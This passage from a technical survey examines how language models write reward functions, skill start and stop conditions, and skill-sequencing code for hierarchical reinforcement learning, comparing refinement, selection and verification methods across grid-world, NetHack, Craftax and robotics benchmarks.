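Across ten seeds, refinement reached 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 86.7% on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in one room to get into another. On KeyCorridor it did far better than the hand-written reward, although the standard deviation was 28.5 points. On LavaGap, the sparse reward alone still worked better than refinement.

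Refinement uses more episodes than one-shot generation, so Wang and colleagues also gave the one-shot functions 4,500 episodes. Success stayed at 58% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose to 54.8% on KeyCorridor, which narrowed refinement's lead there from 56 percentage points to 32.

### How much the diagnosis contributes

The gain could come from the warnings, from the standing list of common mistakes or simply from another attempt. To separate these, the researchers removed parts of the feedback:

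| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Figures, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Figures and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Refinement with only the figures was not clearly better than one-shot generation. The list of mistakes recovered most of the loss on KeyCorridor and about two thirds of it on DoorKey-8×8, even though the list is the same for every function and involves no diagnosis. The warnings added another 16 points on KeyCorridor and 10 on DoorKey-8×8, but neither difference is statistically significant. Almost all of the DoorKey-8×8 gain comes from one of the ten seeds, which reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them, raising the average by 9.9 points.

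A fixed list can just as well go into the first prompt, so Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in which the first function was generated from the fuller prompt, including the list. They tested three models, and each refined result started from the same function and training seed as the one-shot result it was compared with.

| Model | Task | One-shot, full prompt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
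| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is significant after correcting for six comparisons, but that doesn't show that refinement has no effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four seeds improved and six stayed the same, so the test could not have given a significant result however large the improvements were. The test calculates how often the differences would all point the same way if their signs were random. Four differences have 16 possible combinations of signs, and two of those are as one-sided as the observed result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. The correction multiplies this by six, to 0.75.

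With the better prompt, one-shot functions from Haiku had a success rate about 21 percentage points higher on both tasks than with the basic prompt, although the two sets of results come from separate experiments. On DoorKey-8×8, the one-shot functions from DeepSeek V4 Pro left no room for refinement to improve them.

The paper's other experiments also suggest that the 86.7% on KeyCorridor was too high by chance. Haiku's refined functions reached only 46.5% with the better prompt. When the researchers repeated the standard method with three to five seeds as a baseline for other tests, its averages on KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 71%. The DoorKey-8×8 result is solid, since the corresponding averages were all between 93% and 100%.

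### Repairing one function or writing several

Instead of repairing a bad reward function, one can generate several and keep the best. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the difference between runs comes from the function and how much from the random seed. Wang and colleagues trained each of five generated functions with the same five seeds, for 25 runs in all. If the function determines the outcome, the five runs of each function should resemble each other and differ from the runs of the other functions.

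On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance and the training seed for none. The 95% interval for the function's share is wide, from 66% to 100%, because the experiment included only five functions. On KeyCorridor, the function's estimated share was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged hopping body, it was only 7%.

When the function matters this much, training the same one again tells a designer little, and the runs are better spent on new functions. A rough calculation shows how quickly this pays off. Suppose that 58.3% of one-shot functions for DoorKey-8×8 work perfectly, that the rest fail completely, and that a probe always identifies a working function if there is one. The chance that at least one of three functions works is

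1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93

In the experiment, training on the best of three generated functions gave 92.3%. The formula predicts 97% for four functions, close to the 97.6% that refinement reached with up to four. On KeyCorridor, where functions more often work partially, the formula predicts 67% for three functions, and the experiment gave 60.1%. Refinement averaged higher there, but the difference was not significant. Both methods reached 24.3% on UnlockPickup.

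A mixed method also did well. It generated two reward functions, kept the better one, asked for two revisions based on the figures alone and trained on the best of all four. Haiku reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor with this method, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% with diagnostic refinement. Both methods used the same full prompt and the same number of calls and episodes. These differences are not significant either, but they give no reason to prefer diagnosis to selection.

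*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) supports running the search several times. It compares Eureka with a new method, LEARN-Opt, on five simulated control tasks. Each method ran ten complete searches per task, and in each search the small model GPT-4.1 nano wrote 40 reward functions. On new seeds, both methods did worse on average than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, but the best of the ten searches often beat the default. For a four-legged robot learning to run, the default reward led to a speed of 7.0, while Eureka's searches averaged 5.6 and the best reached 7.8. That best result is somewhat inflated, because the same test runs were used to choose it and to score it.

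Selection can also favour functions that happened to suit one seed. LEARN-Opt's best reward for opening a drawer scored 0.82 on the seed used in the search but only 0.52 on four others. *MLREF* reports a related problem in versions of its method with parts removed, which often chose functions that did well during the search but worse in the final test. The full method's choices held up in that test on three tasks. A designer should therefore retrain the winning function with new seeds before relying on it. For a task like Hopper, where the function explains little of the variance, comparing even two functions requires several runs of each.

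Refinement can also make a reward function worse. In the experiments of *MLREF*, Eureka's results on a task where robot hands throw and catch an object fell sharply after a strong first round. MLREF guards against this by storing the separate terms of its reward functions. If all the new versions fall too far below the best result so far, it goes back to the earlier set of terms. Wang and colleagues' loop, by contrast, always continues from the latest revision. Going back doesn't guarantee a better final result, though, since Eureka still finished ahead on the catching task, scoring 0.72 to MLREF's 0.64.

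Training uses the most resources in all these methods. Wang and colleagues paid about $9.49 for 466 language model calls, whereas one full training run in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, shortened the runs during their search and tried to discard bad reward functions before training. They had GPT-4o write ten functions per round and kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgments of recorded driving. This screening became reliably better than guessing only after about 100 judgments, but each search collected at most 40.

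The generated reward functions were also less varied than they looked. After the researchers adjusted the weights of the terms, the functions' scores correlated almost perfectly with those of the best one. Drawing more functions from the same prompt may therefore yield only different weightings of the same ideas.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

A warning can also mislead the model into damaging a good function. Under the DoorKey function with one-time bonuses of 0.5, an agent that always picks up the key and opens the door but hasn't yet found the goal earns about 1 per episode and has a success rate of zero. These figures trigger the warning of reward hacking, even though the agent has learned most of the task.

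This may have happened on KeyCorridor. When Wang and colleagues switched off that warning, average success over three seeds rose from 71% to 100%. But when they switched off the plateau warning, which could not have appeared in a 500-episode probe, success fell to 18%. Chance alone can evidently move a three-seed average by 53 points, so the 29-point rise is weak evidence of false alarms.

No threshold setting suits every task. Raising the mean reward needed for a reward-hacking warning from 0.3 to 1.0 increased success on DoorKey-8×8 from 80% to 99% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%, again with only about five seeds each. Lengthening the probes from 500 to 800 episodes looked more promising, as all three KeyCorridor seeds then reached 100%.

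The script's clearest mistake was on the two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which reward the agent at every step for moving forward and have no success condition. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The script misclassified this as reward hacking and issued a warning in every round, and Claude Haiku responded by removing useful terms from its reward function. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,040 after refinement, compared with 2,190 for one-shot functions. That difference is small relative to the spread between seeds, so the evidence that the diagnosis was wrong is stronger than the evidence that it lowered the return.

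The researchers replaced the test with one that compares the average return in the two halves of a probe and warns the model if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the results, 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper, were still no better than those of one-shot generation. On Hopper, the real problem was that training was too short. With the default reward, training for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the return from 453 to 882, a far larger gain than any change to the reward function produced.

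Gran Turismo has a finishing position but no simple measure of good driving, and the task included obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained agents with five generated reward functions in each round. GPT-4.1 chose the best agent from videos and driving data, and one of the researchers wrote comments on it for the next prompt. All ten searches produced an agent that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Eight out of ten did so when the system trained only one function per round and a human still wrote the comments. Only three out of ten did so when the system trained five functions per round but a language model wrote the comments.

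GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs of agents, almost as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%), so the choice of agent was probably not the main problem. The part that had changed was the comments, which a model now wrote, and without human guidance the searches drifted towards agents that broke the limits. Selecting among several functions helped but did not make up for poor feedback.

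To use success-based diagnosis for a skill, a designer has to define success. For fetching a key, a natural choice is to count an attempt as successful when the termination function returns true, indicating that the agent has the key. But if a bug prevents that function from ever returning true, every attempt counts as a failure. The script may then report reward hacking when the reward function is correct, and the model will rewrite the reward instead of correcting the termination condition.

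## Writing the conditions that start and stop a skill

The initiation function determines which skills the sequencing code may call in a given state, and so which states each skill is trained in. In MaestroMotif, the Discoverer skill can start anywhere and ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper, which needs an altar. The termination function determines when control goes back to the sequencing code. It usually also determines which later rewards count towards the skill's return.

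This second effect can make a skill learn the wrong behavior. Suppose the Descender is ten steps from a staircase, where it would earn a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, its position has a value of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91. Then an altar comes into view and the Worshipper takes over. If the training algorithm treats this as the end of the Descender's attempt, with no reward to follow, the position has a value of 0 and the Descender learns to stay away from altars. If the algorithm adds the estimated value of continuing, the interruption does no harm. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives each task two functions. One decides when the objective that its policy trains on ends, and the other decides when its turn ends after a higher level has called it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning normally uses the same function for both.

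### Four reasons to stop

A skill can stop because it has succeeded or run out of time, because continuing is dangerous, or because something more urgent has come up.

A skill that stops on success needs a test for the result. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) had a language model invent skills for Craftax and other environments and write such a test for each one. The test for crafting a stone pickaxe checks whether the inventory contains one, and passing it also triggers the reward. The model also writes an ordered list of start conditions (wood, stone and a crafting table nearby) and names another skill to run if a condition is not met. An agent without stone switches to mining stone. This avoids the bug in the DoorKey example, where the sequencing code chose a skill that could not start and nothing ran.

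A timeout ends attempts that have stopped making progress. CODE-SHARP gives the agent a new target after 200 steps without progress on the current skill. A timer can also replace the success test. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, using a simulated two-armed robot for which one model chooses commands and another carries them out. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 57.4% of the time with a success test and 52.4% with a fixed timer of eight seconds. When the model predicted how long each command would take, success fell to 43.5%. On short tasks, the timer did about as well as the success test.

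In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract forbidden objects from an instruction, such as the plants and printer in a request not to bump into them. Code then checks after every step whether the agent has touched one. If so, the agent gets a penalty and the whole episode ends. Without the penalty, an agent that expects only negative rewards from then on would benefit from ending the episode early. This kind of test does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns from them. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent took about 1.5 million training samples to stop touching a forbidden stone.

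A more urgent skill interrupts the running one when it becomes available. CODE-SHARP allows this by determining the active skill again at every step. The old skill could have continued after an interruption or a timeout, so its training should include the estimated value of continuing, which isn't needed after a success. The log should record why each skill stopped, because a count of stops doesn't distinguish successes from timeouts.

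### The prompts in MaestroMotif

MaestroMotif's prompt for the initiation function covers start conditions for only two skills, the Merchant and the Worshipper. The other three can start at any time. The function receives the characters around the player, their colours, a table of colours and the number of items the player is carrying. Before writing any code, the model has to list the relevant characters and their code numbers. It also has to use the colours, because in NetHack one character can stand for several things. An @, for example, can be a shopkeeper or another human, including the player.

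The termination function receives the name of the running skill, how long it has run, the current and previous dungeon depth, and the results of the two start conditions. The prompt describes each skill in a sentence and adds one strict rule that the current skill must stop if the Merchant or the Worshipper can start.

These inputs limit what the function can detect. A change in depth shows that the Descender or the Ascender has succeeded. But no input measures how much of the level the Discoverer has explored or whether the Merchant has sold anything, so these two skills can stop only because of elapsed time, a change of level or the start conditions. The inputs also omit the player's health, so the function cannot detect that the player is about to die and stop the skill.

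If the code followed the strict rule literally, the Merchant would usually have to stop after its first step because its start condition would still be true. The generated sequencing code checks the Merchant's condition first, so it would choose the Merchant again, and the agent would keep acting as the Merchant for as long as the condition held. A time limit would never take effect if the clock restarted with each choice. If training also ended the return at every stop, the Merchant would learn only from its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. A better rule would exempt the skill that is already running, but the prompt does not include this exception.

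Klissarov and colleagues had the model test and revise its sequencing code, but not the functions that decide when a skill starts and stops, which they considered much simpler. These functions averaged 810 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 9,030 for the sequencing code. They stayed fixed while the skills trained, so any error would have affected the whole run. None of the experiments that removed or changed parts of the system tested these functions separately.

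MaestroMotif's results indirectly show that its start conditions worked at least some of the time. On average, its agents made 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers and found out whether 1.60 items were cursed, while agents trained separately for each of these tasks averaged at most 0.09 and 0.05. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that adapting the functions during training could make skill learning much more efficient.

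### Check functions in HYVIN

In *Hypothesis, Verification, and Induction* (AAAI 2024), Peng, Hu and colleagues tested generated conditions before relying on them. Their system, HYVIN, works on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "open the green door". ChatGPT splits an instruction into subgoals and writes a yes-or-no check function for each. These functions can call ready-made perception functions, such as one that lists the objects in view.

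PPO then trains a separate policy for each subgoal, using the check function as both the reward and the signal to stop. Once the agent reaches a subgoal, training on it ends and the system saves the successful actions. HYVIN accepts the plan only if every check function returns yes and the environment confirms that the whole task is complete. This verification has a limit of 3,000 steps.

HYVIN next groups accepted subgoals with similar descriptions and trains one general skill per group. During this training, it replays the saved actions to put the agent in a suitable starting state, instead of using a generated initiation function. Without the replay, learning was clearly slower and the agent could not learn some skills. For new instructions, ChatGPT writes programs that call the finished skills.

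The table shows success rates on 100 new instructions per level, averaged over three repetitions. The version without general skills only writes and verifies plans.

| BabyAI level | HYVIN | Without general skills | Imitation of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 99.9% | 82.1% | 99.8% |
| Pick up an object | 92.9% | 73.8% | 99.8% |
| Put one object next to another | 91.9% | 85.4% | 97.7% |
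| Open a door | 92.4% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Combined instructions | 78.9% | 13.5% | 87.7% |
| Hardest level | 75.9% | 8.6% | 77% |

The imitation method needed 10,000 demonstrations for each of the first three levels and a million for each of the others. HYVIN reached 85.9% on the hardest level when it used GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT.

On the easiest level, the plans and their check functions were good enough to solve 82.1% of the tasks without general skills. The remaining failures do not show how many checks were wrong, because a correct check also fails verification if the policy cannot reach the subgoal in time. In Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based, HYVIN verified 66.9% of the tasks that required wood but only 2.1% of those that required getting from stone to iron, with a limit of 50,000 steps. The policy's failure to reach the subgoal in time probably explains this gap, since checking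 an inventory for iron is no harder than checking it for wood.

Verification can also accept a wrong check. Suppose the check for "pick up the key" returns yes as soon as the agent is next to the key. The policy for the next subgoal may then learn to pick up the key, and the whole task still succeeds. The error shows up only when a program calls the pick-up skill and relies on the agent holding the key afterwards.

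### How often generated checks are wrong

Bornemann and colleagues compared their generated success tests with correct ones that they had matched to each skill by hand. They ran a fixed policy for at least 150 episodes per skill and compared how often it passed each test. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of Craftax, 9.6% of the generated tests were wrong, while none were wrong in a MiniGrid-like world or a simulated kitchen. All the observed errors were in tests for killing monsters, which counted a monster as dead when it disappeared, even though the game also removes monsters that are out of sight.

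These figures cover only skills that CODE-SHARP accepted, meaning those whose success rate rose by more than five percentage points in a trial training run. Because a test that never returns true fails this requirement, the filter may have removed some errors of that kind while leaving tests that return true too easily, which can pass.

In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote success tests for 18 robot tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. The generated tests agreed with the official ones on 95.9% of 900 recorded attempts. They agreed on every attempt at 13 of the tasks, so the roughly 37 disagreements were all in the other five. Each task had 50 attempts, so if the official tests are right, the generated tests were wrong about 15% of the time on those five tasks.

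Official success tests are not always right. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited the tests for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks, including RoboCasa365. A language model compared each instruction with the code of its test, looked for states where the two might disagree and built those states in the simulator. The audit found 61 faults in 49 tasks. In 40 cases the test passed an unfinished task, and in 21 it rejected a finished one. Tests in RoboCasa365 often left out conditions that the instruction required, so a generated test that disagrees with the official one may be better.

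Developers often validate a success test by running a scripted expert. According to the audit, this check is too weak because an expert completes the task properly and never reaches the states where a faulty test gives the wrong answer. The recordings in *SEES* have a related limitation, since they come from a policy that had not trained on the generated tests. Reinforcement learning on a faulty test would reward the policy for finding the test's faults.

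There is less evidence on start conditions. A manual inspection in *TESS* (2026) found that generated functions for the conditions and effects of household actions were mostly accurate but missed special cases. For example, they let an agent operate other objects while both its hands were full, or open a running dishwasher.

False reports of success can harm performance more than missed successes. Hu and colleagues deliberately corrupted their success detector, a model that takes images and simulator data as input, in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Errors at 10% did no harm. At the higher rates, false reports of success damaged performance badly, probably because the system moved on to the next command too soon, while missed successes did only moderate damage.

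That second result probably does not carry over to generated code. The artificial errors were independent, so a detector that misses half of all successes would miss five in a row only 3% of the time. A bug in code gives the same wrong answer whenever the agent is in the same state, so repeating a test that checks for the wrong object does not help.

Requiring more evidence reduces false successes. In *SEES*, a test has to return true for three steps in a row, which rules out an object that is only passing through the right position. *ReinforceGen* (2025) describes a stricter stop test for robot skills:

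T(s) = T₀(s) · [p(s) > ε]

Here T₀ is a hand-written test, and the bracket is 1 if a second score p(s) exceeds the threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The skill stops only when the test passes and the score exceeds ε. Adding the second condition can remove false successes, but it cannot remove missed successes and may add more.

### How each error appears in the log

| Error | Sign in the log | How to confirm it |
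|---|---|---|
| The start test never returns true | The skill has no starts, even in long runs | Run the test on recorded states where the skill should be able to start |
| The start test returns true wrongly | Many starts, few successes and many timeouts | Compare the starting states of failed and successful attempts |
| The skill stops too early | Short attempts and high reported success, but the next skill fails | Measure the result with a variable that the stop test does not use |
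| The skill never stops | Every attempt lasts until the time limit or the end of the episode | Search the recordings for moments when the goal was already reached |
| Two skills interrupt each other | The same two names alternate, with only a few steps each | Check whether the task advances during the alternation |

A skill that never starts may need a rare situation, such as the presence of an altar. A half-trained policy can also cause many failed starts, even when the condition is sound. In CODE-SHARP, one skill for killing an orc sent the agent down to the dungeon before it had made a stone sword. Correcting the order of the conditions improved the success rate without retraining.

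Stopping too early is the hardest error to notice when the same test also provides the reward. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, based on the monster error in CODE-SHARP:

```python
def must_stop_defeat_zombie(s_prev, s):      # wrong
    return s_prev.zombies_in_view > 0 and s.zombies_in_view == 0

def reward_defeat_zombie(s_prev, s):
    return 1.0 if must_stop_defeat_zombie(s_prev, s) else 0.0
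```

Suppose a fight takes 12 steps and the agent wins 80% of the time. With γ = 0.99, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.72. Walking away until the zombie is out of view takes four steps and always works, so it is worth 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, and the agent learns to walk away. If the zombie catches up after another four steps each time, the skill can start again, and in 800 steps the agent collects a reward of 100 without killing a zombie.

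The logged success rate is 100%. Wang and colleagues' diagnosis script would stop searching here, because it accepts any function whose policy succeeds in at least 95% of episodes. A count of kills would reveal the error immediately. The full version of Craftax keeps such a count, so the stop test there can check whether it has gone up.

In Craftax-Classic, CODE-SHARP's agent defeated a zombie in 13.5% of test episodes, compared with 97.3% for an agent trained with ELLM, an older method. The faulty tests may be part of the reason, but Bornemann and colleagues did not check this.

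MaestroMotif keeps the reward separate from the stop test, so an incorrect stop test cannot by itself produce reward for the skill. It can still end an attempt before the skill has received its reward. The reported number of completed attempts then rises while the reward per attempt stays low, and this mismatch makes the error easier to spot.

When skills keep interrupting each other, their start and stop conditions are often too close together. One program in Bornemann and colleagues' paper sends the agent to drink whenever its water is below the maximum, and to eat only when its water is full. Water runs down while the agent looks for food, so the program can send it back to drink before it has eaten. The usual remedy is two thresholds, for example starting to drink when water falls below 4 and stopping when it reaches 9.

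Alternating between two skills is sometimes useful, however. On a dark level of Craftax, CODE-SHARP created one skill for walking to the edge of the lit area and another for placing a torch there. Each torch moves the edge outwards, so the agent explores the level by switching back and forth between the two skills.

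## Writing the code that chooses the next skill

When a skill stops, the sequencing code must choose the next one, and the right choice often depends on past events that are no longer visible in the current state. In "Golden Exit", one of MaestroMotif's test tasks, the agent must alternate between the first three dungeon levels until it has at least 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, and then try to quit the game. The screen looks much the same after the 24th monster as after the 25th, but a program can distinguish them with a counter and an if-statement. A neural network trained on a single reward would have to learn to count over thousands of steps, and it would be rewarded only in the rare games where it completed the whole task.

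Giving such a network's designer more information doesn't solve the problem. Klissarov and colleagues added all the prior knowledge from MaestroMotif's prompts to the older Motif method, which trains one policy on one reward. Motif's success rate at reaching the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, stayed at 9%, compared with 46% for MaestroMotif.

The role of memory is easy to see in a formula from Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HuGo*, a system in which a language model writes the high-level controller of a humanoid robot:

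(aₜ, mₜ) = π(oₜ, mₜ₋₁)

At step t, the program π reads the observation oₜ and its own memory from the previous step, mₜ₋₁. It returns the updated memory mₜ and a command aₜ for a fixed low-level policy that moves the joints. When the robot has to press a button, the memory might hold the current phase, such as approaching, aligning or pressing. Code is also useful because a program written in advance can run at every control step, whereas a language model is too slow to call that often. Some systems still have the model choose skills during execution. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes one in which the skills are code.

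*Code as Policies* (2022) was an early example of a language model writing this kind of controller. Given example instructions with matching programs, the model wrote programs for new instructions. These programs processed the output of object detectors and called ready-made control functions. The model could also call a function that didn't exist yet and write it afterwards. *Voyager* (2023), which played Minecraft, saved its skills as code in a library that later programs could reuse. It revised its programs using error messages, feedback from the game and the model's own check of whether the task was complete.

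Such programs depend heavily on the functions they can call. A survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), notes that Code as Policies was limited to what its perception functions could describe and its control functions could do. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven robot-arm tasks. Success rates rose when the models had high-level functions and fell when they had to build the same behaviour from low-level ones. Programs written by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched them on its first attempt, although the experts could debug their programs before the test and the models could not. In sequencing code, the trained skills are the high-level functions, so they make the program easier to write but limit it to the behaviour they cover.

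### How MaestroMotif writes its sequencing code

MaestroMotif produces its sequencing code in five steps:

1. The designer describes each of the five skills in a sentence and gives a strategy in plain English. The strategy for training is to explore the first few levels on the way down to a maximum depth, then go back up, with interruptions whenever the Merchant or the Worshipper can start.
2. Llama 3.1 405B writes a unit test, a short program that tries out the code. The prompt supplies a template with a loop of 20 turns, and the model fills in how the dungeon depth changes after each skill.
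3. The next prompt contains this test and requests a Python class with a method called `select_skill`. The method receives the current skill, the dungeon depth and the results of the two start conditions, and returns the name of the next skill. The model may add attributes, variables that keep their values between calls, as the program's memory.
4. The system runs the test, which prints the chosen skill and the depth for each turn.
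5. The same model reads this printed trace and decides whether it fits the strategy. If not, the model goes through its code line by line and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times.

The template contains no assertions (statements that automatically fail a test when a value is wrong), so the only check is the model's reading of the trace. In a published trace for the training strategy, the simulated player explores each level down to the fifth, climbs back up to the first and starts down again. If the program never sent the player back up, a trace like this would show it.

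For a new task, the prompt also includes the existing class, an explanation of how the branches of the dungeon connect, and a note about two ready-made methods for travelling between them, so the designer still supplies a good deal of knowledge about the game. At $3 per million tokens, an average program costs about three cents to generate.

Klissarov and colleagues compared Llama models of several sizes and found that larger models wrote clearly better sequencing code. Rewriting the code after the unit test significantly improved the results of the 405B model but made no significant difference for the smaller ones. This may be because the same model has to simulate the game, recognise a bad trace and then find the mistake, and a weak model could fail at any of these steps. The researchers did not test these abilities separately. They also generated the sequencing code only three times for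 each result, so they could have missed a small benefit for the smaller models.

The choice of model matters in robotics too. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), nine agent configurations wrote and revised programs for 25 simulated tasks, and their success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%.

### Tracing the program for "Discovery Hunger"

In the task "Discovery Hunger", the agent must enter the Gnomish Mines, eat something there after getting hungry, and then reach the Delphi, a level of the main dungeon where the Oracle lives. Klissarov and colleagues published one of the generated programs for it. This is its main method, shortened and with some names changed:

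```python
def perform_task(self, depth, branch):
    if not self.explored_mines:
        if branch != MINES:
            return self.reach_gnomish_mines(depth, branch)
        self.explored_mines = True     # set on arrival
        return "discoverer"
    if not self.eaten_food:
        self.eaten_food = True         # set before the skill runs
        return "discoverer"
    if branch != MAIN:
        return self.reach_dungeons_of_doom(depth, branch)
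    return "descender" if depth < 9 else "discoverer"
```

Both attributes start as false. Suppose that the staircase to the Mines is on level 2, that the player finds it at the first attempt and that every skill does its job. The program then makes these choices:

| Call | Player's position | Skill chosen | `explored_mines` | `eaten_food` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1, main dungeon | Descender | False | False |
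| 2 | Level 2, main dungeon | Descender | False | False |
| 3 | Level 3, Mines | Discoverer | True | False |
| 4 | Level 3, Mines | Discoverer | True | True |
| 5 | Level 3, Mines | Ascender | True | True |
| 6–12 | Levels 2 to 8, main dungeon | Descender | True | True |
| 13 | Level 9, main dungeon | Discoverer | True | True |

The error is in call 4. The program sets `eaten_food` to true when it chooses the Discoverer, without checking whether the player is hungry, has any food or eats it. Once the Discoverer stops, for whatever reason, the program treats the meal as finished and leaves the Mines.

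The player may still eat in time. Klissarov and colleagues describe a successful game in which the player got hungry after a few hundred turns and then ate, so the program works if the two Discoverer runs last that long. But with a shopkeeper or an altar in view, MaestroMotif's strict stopping rule could end each Discoverer run after one step.

Some missing checks are harmless. The program never tests whether the player has reached the Delphi, but the Delphi is always somewhere between levels 5 and 9, so a player who takes the stairs down to level 9 must pass through it.

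The prompt probably contributed to the error, because it stated that food is found by activating the Discoverer in the Mines, which is close to the assumption built into the program. But the prompt also required the model to write separate methods that simulate changes to any new attribute, and to call them from the unit test, not from `perform_task`. The published class has no such methods, and `perform_task` changes both attributes itself.

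The version that played the game may have behaved differently from the published one. Klissarov and colleagues report that after the model defines new attributes, they have it write code that gets the attributes' values from the game. The published program does not include this code. If that code updated `eaten_food` before every call, it would overwrite the premature value, and the program would keep choosing the Discoverer until the player had eaten.

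Connecting `eaten_food` to the game is also harder than connecting an attribute such as the player's experience level, which the game always displays. The player can get hungry and eat during a single Discoverer run, while `perform_task` runs only between skills. A separate function would have to watch every step of the game, for example:

```python
def after_each_step(self, hungry, branch):
    if branch == MINES and self.was_hungry and not hungry:
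        self.eaten_food = True
    self.was_hungry = hungry
```

Even this version can be wrong, because a successful prayer can also end hunger in NetHack. A better function would check for the message the game prints when the player finishes eating.

The published class has at least two other weak points. The method for returning to the main dungeon handles only the first level of the Mines. If the player is one level deeper, it falls back on the general exploration strategy, which can send the player further down before going back up. The `select_skill` method also lacks a default, so it returns no skill if the Merchant or the Worshipper has just stopped and neither can start again. The training program has a final `else` that returns the Discoverer in this case.

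We can't tell from the success rate alone how much these errors matter. MaestroMotif completed "Discovery Hunger" in about 8% of games, but a correct program could do as badly if the skills were unreliable. The task has roughly five stages: finding the Mines, surviving until hungry, eating, getting back and reaching the Delphi. If each stage succeeded 60% of the time, all five would succeed in 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of games. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robot programs, where an error in the middle of a long task shows up only at the end unless the program tests the state along the way.

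### Why a self-written test misses this

The model writes both the program and the simulated game that tests it. The template only requires it to simulate changes in depth. Unless the model also adds hunger and food, the Discoverer just uses up a turn in the simulation. If the test prints `eaten_food`, the value changes to true in the Mines, where the strategy calls for a meal. The trace looks right because the simulation has no meal to check that value against.

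The template also calls methods of the class to check the start conditions of the Merchant and the Worshipper. In the published first draft, these methods are placeholders that always return false. A test with these placeholders never runs the lines that choose the two skills, so it can't show what happens after either skill stops.

The software study *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's mistakes carry over into its tests. The researchers collected faulty programs from five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. Prompting the models to reason step by step first made no apparent difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers had removed the easiest faults to detect.

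In MaestroMotif, the model writes the first version of the test before the code, which is the better order. For tasks like "Discovery Hunger", however, the model has to extend the test to cover its new attributes in the same answer as the program, so it can build the same wrong assumption into both.

This problem may be smaller when a model tests its own code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) also found that tests written from incorrect code tend to accept that code, but the models seemed less misled by their own mistakes than by those of others. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), models corrected their programs more reliably with intermediate values from the run than with test results alone. MaestroMotif's trace shows intermediate values, but they come from an invented game.

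Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not foolproof and suggest giving the model traces from the real game. HuGo works similarly. Choi and colleagues run each program from several starting positions, and the language model studies the recorded numbers and selected video frames from one failed attempt. It then proposes a small change to the code. The system keeps the change only if the success rate rises, and gives up after three failed changes in a row. On a physical robot, three accepted changes raised one program's success rate from 20% to 90%. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) used a similar approach, with Claude Opus 5.5 revising the code after practice runs in simulation.

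This method would probably have exposed the hunger error, because the model would have seen a player leave the Mines without eating. But the method needs a reliable success test and enough trials. If two programs each succeed half the time and each gets 20 independent trials, the second scores higher than the first about 44% of the time by luck. The model also needs readable feedback. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, printed output and error messages from earlier attempts improved most models' results. Adding raw camera images made the results worse than text alone, while written descriptions of changes in the scene improved them.

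### Plans over operators

Another way to catch such errors is to restrict what the model can write. In classical planning, an operator describes a skill by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it changes. Klissarov and colleagues trace this idea back to STRIPS, an early planning system, and to PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For DoorKey, the operators could look like this:

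| Skill | Must hold before | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch_key | key within reach | has key | key within reach |
| open_door | has key, door locked | door open | door locked |
| reach_goal | door open | at goal | none |

A plan is a list of these skills. A short script checks the plan by starting with the facts that hold at the beginning and updating them after each skill in order. If a skill's requirements don't hold when its turn comes, the plan is invalid. This check doesn't require running the environment or querying the language model.

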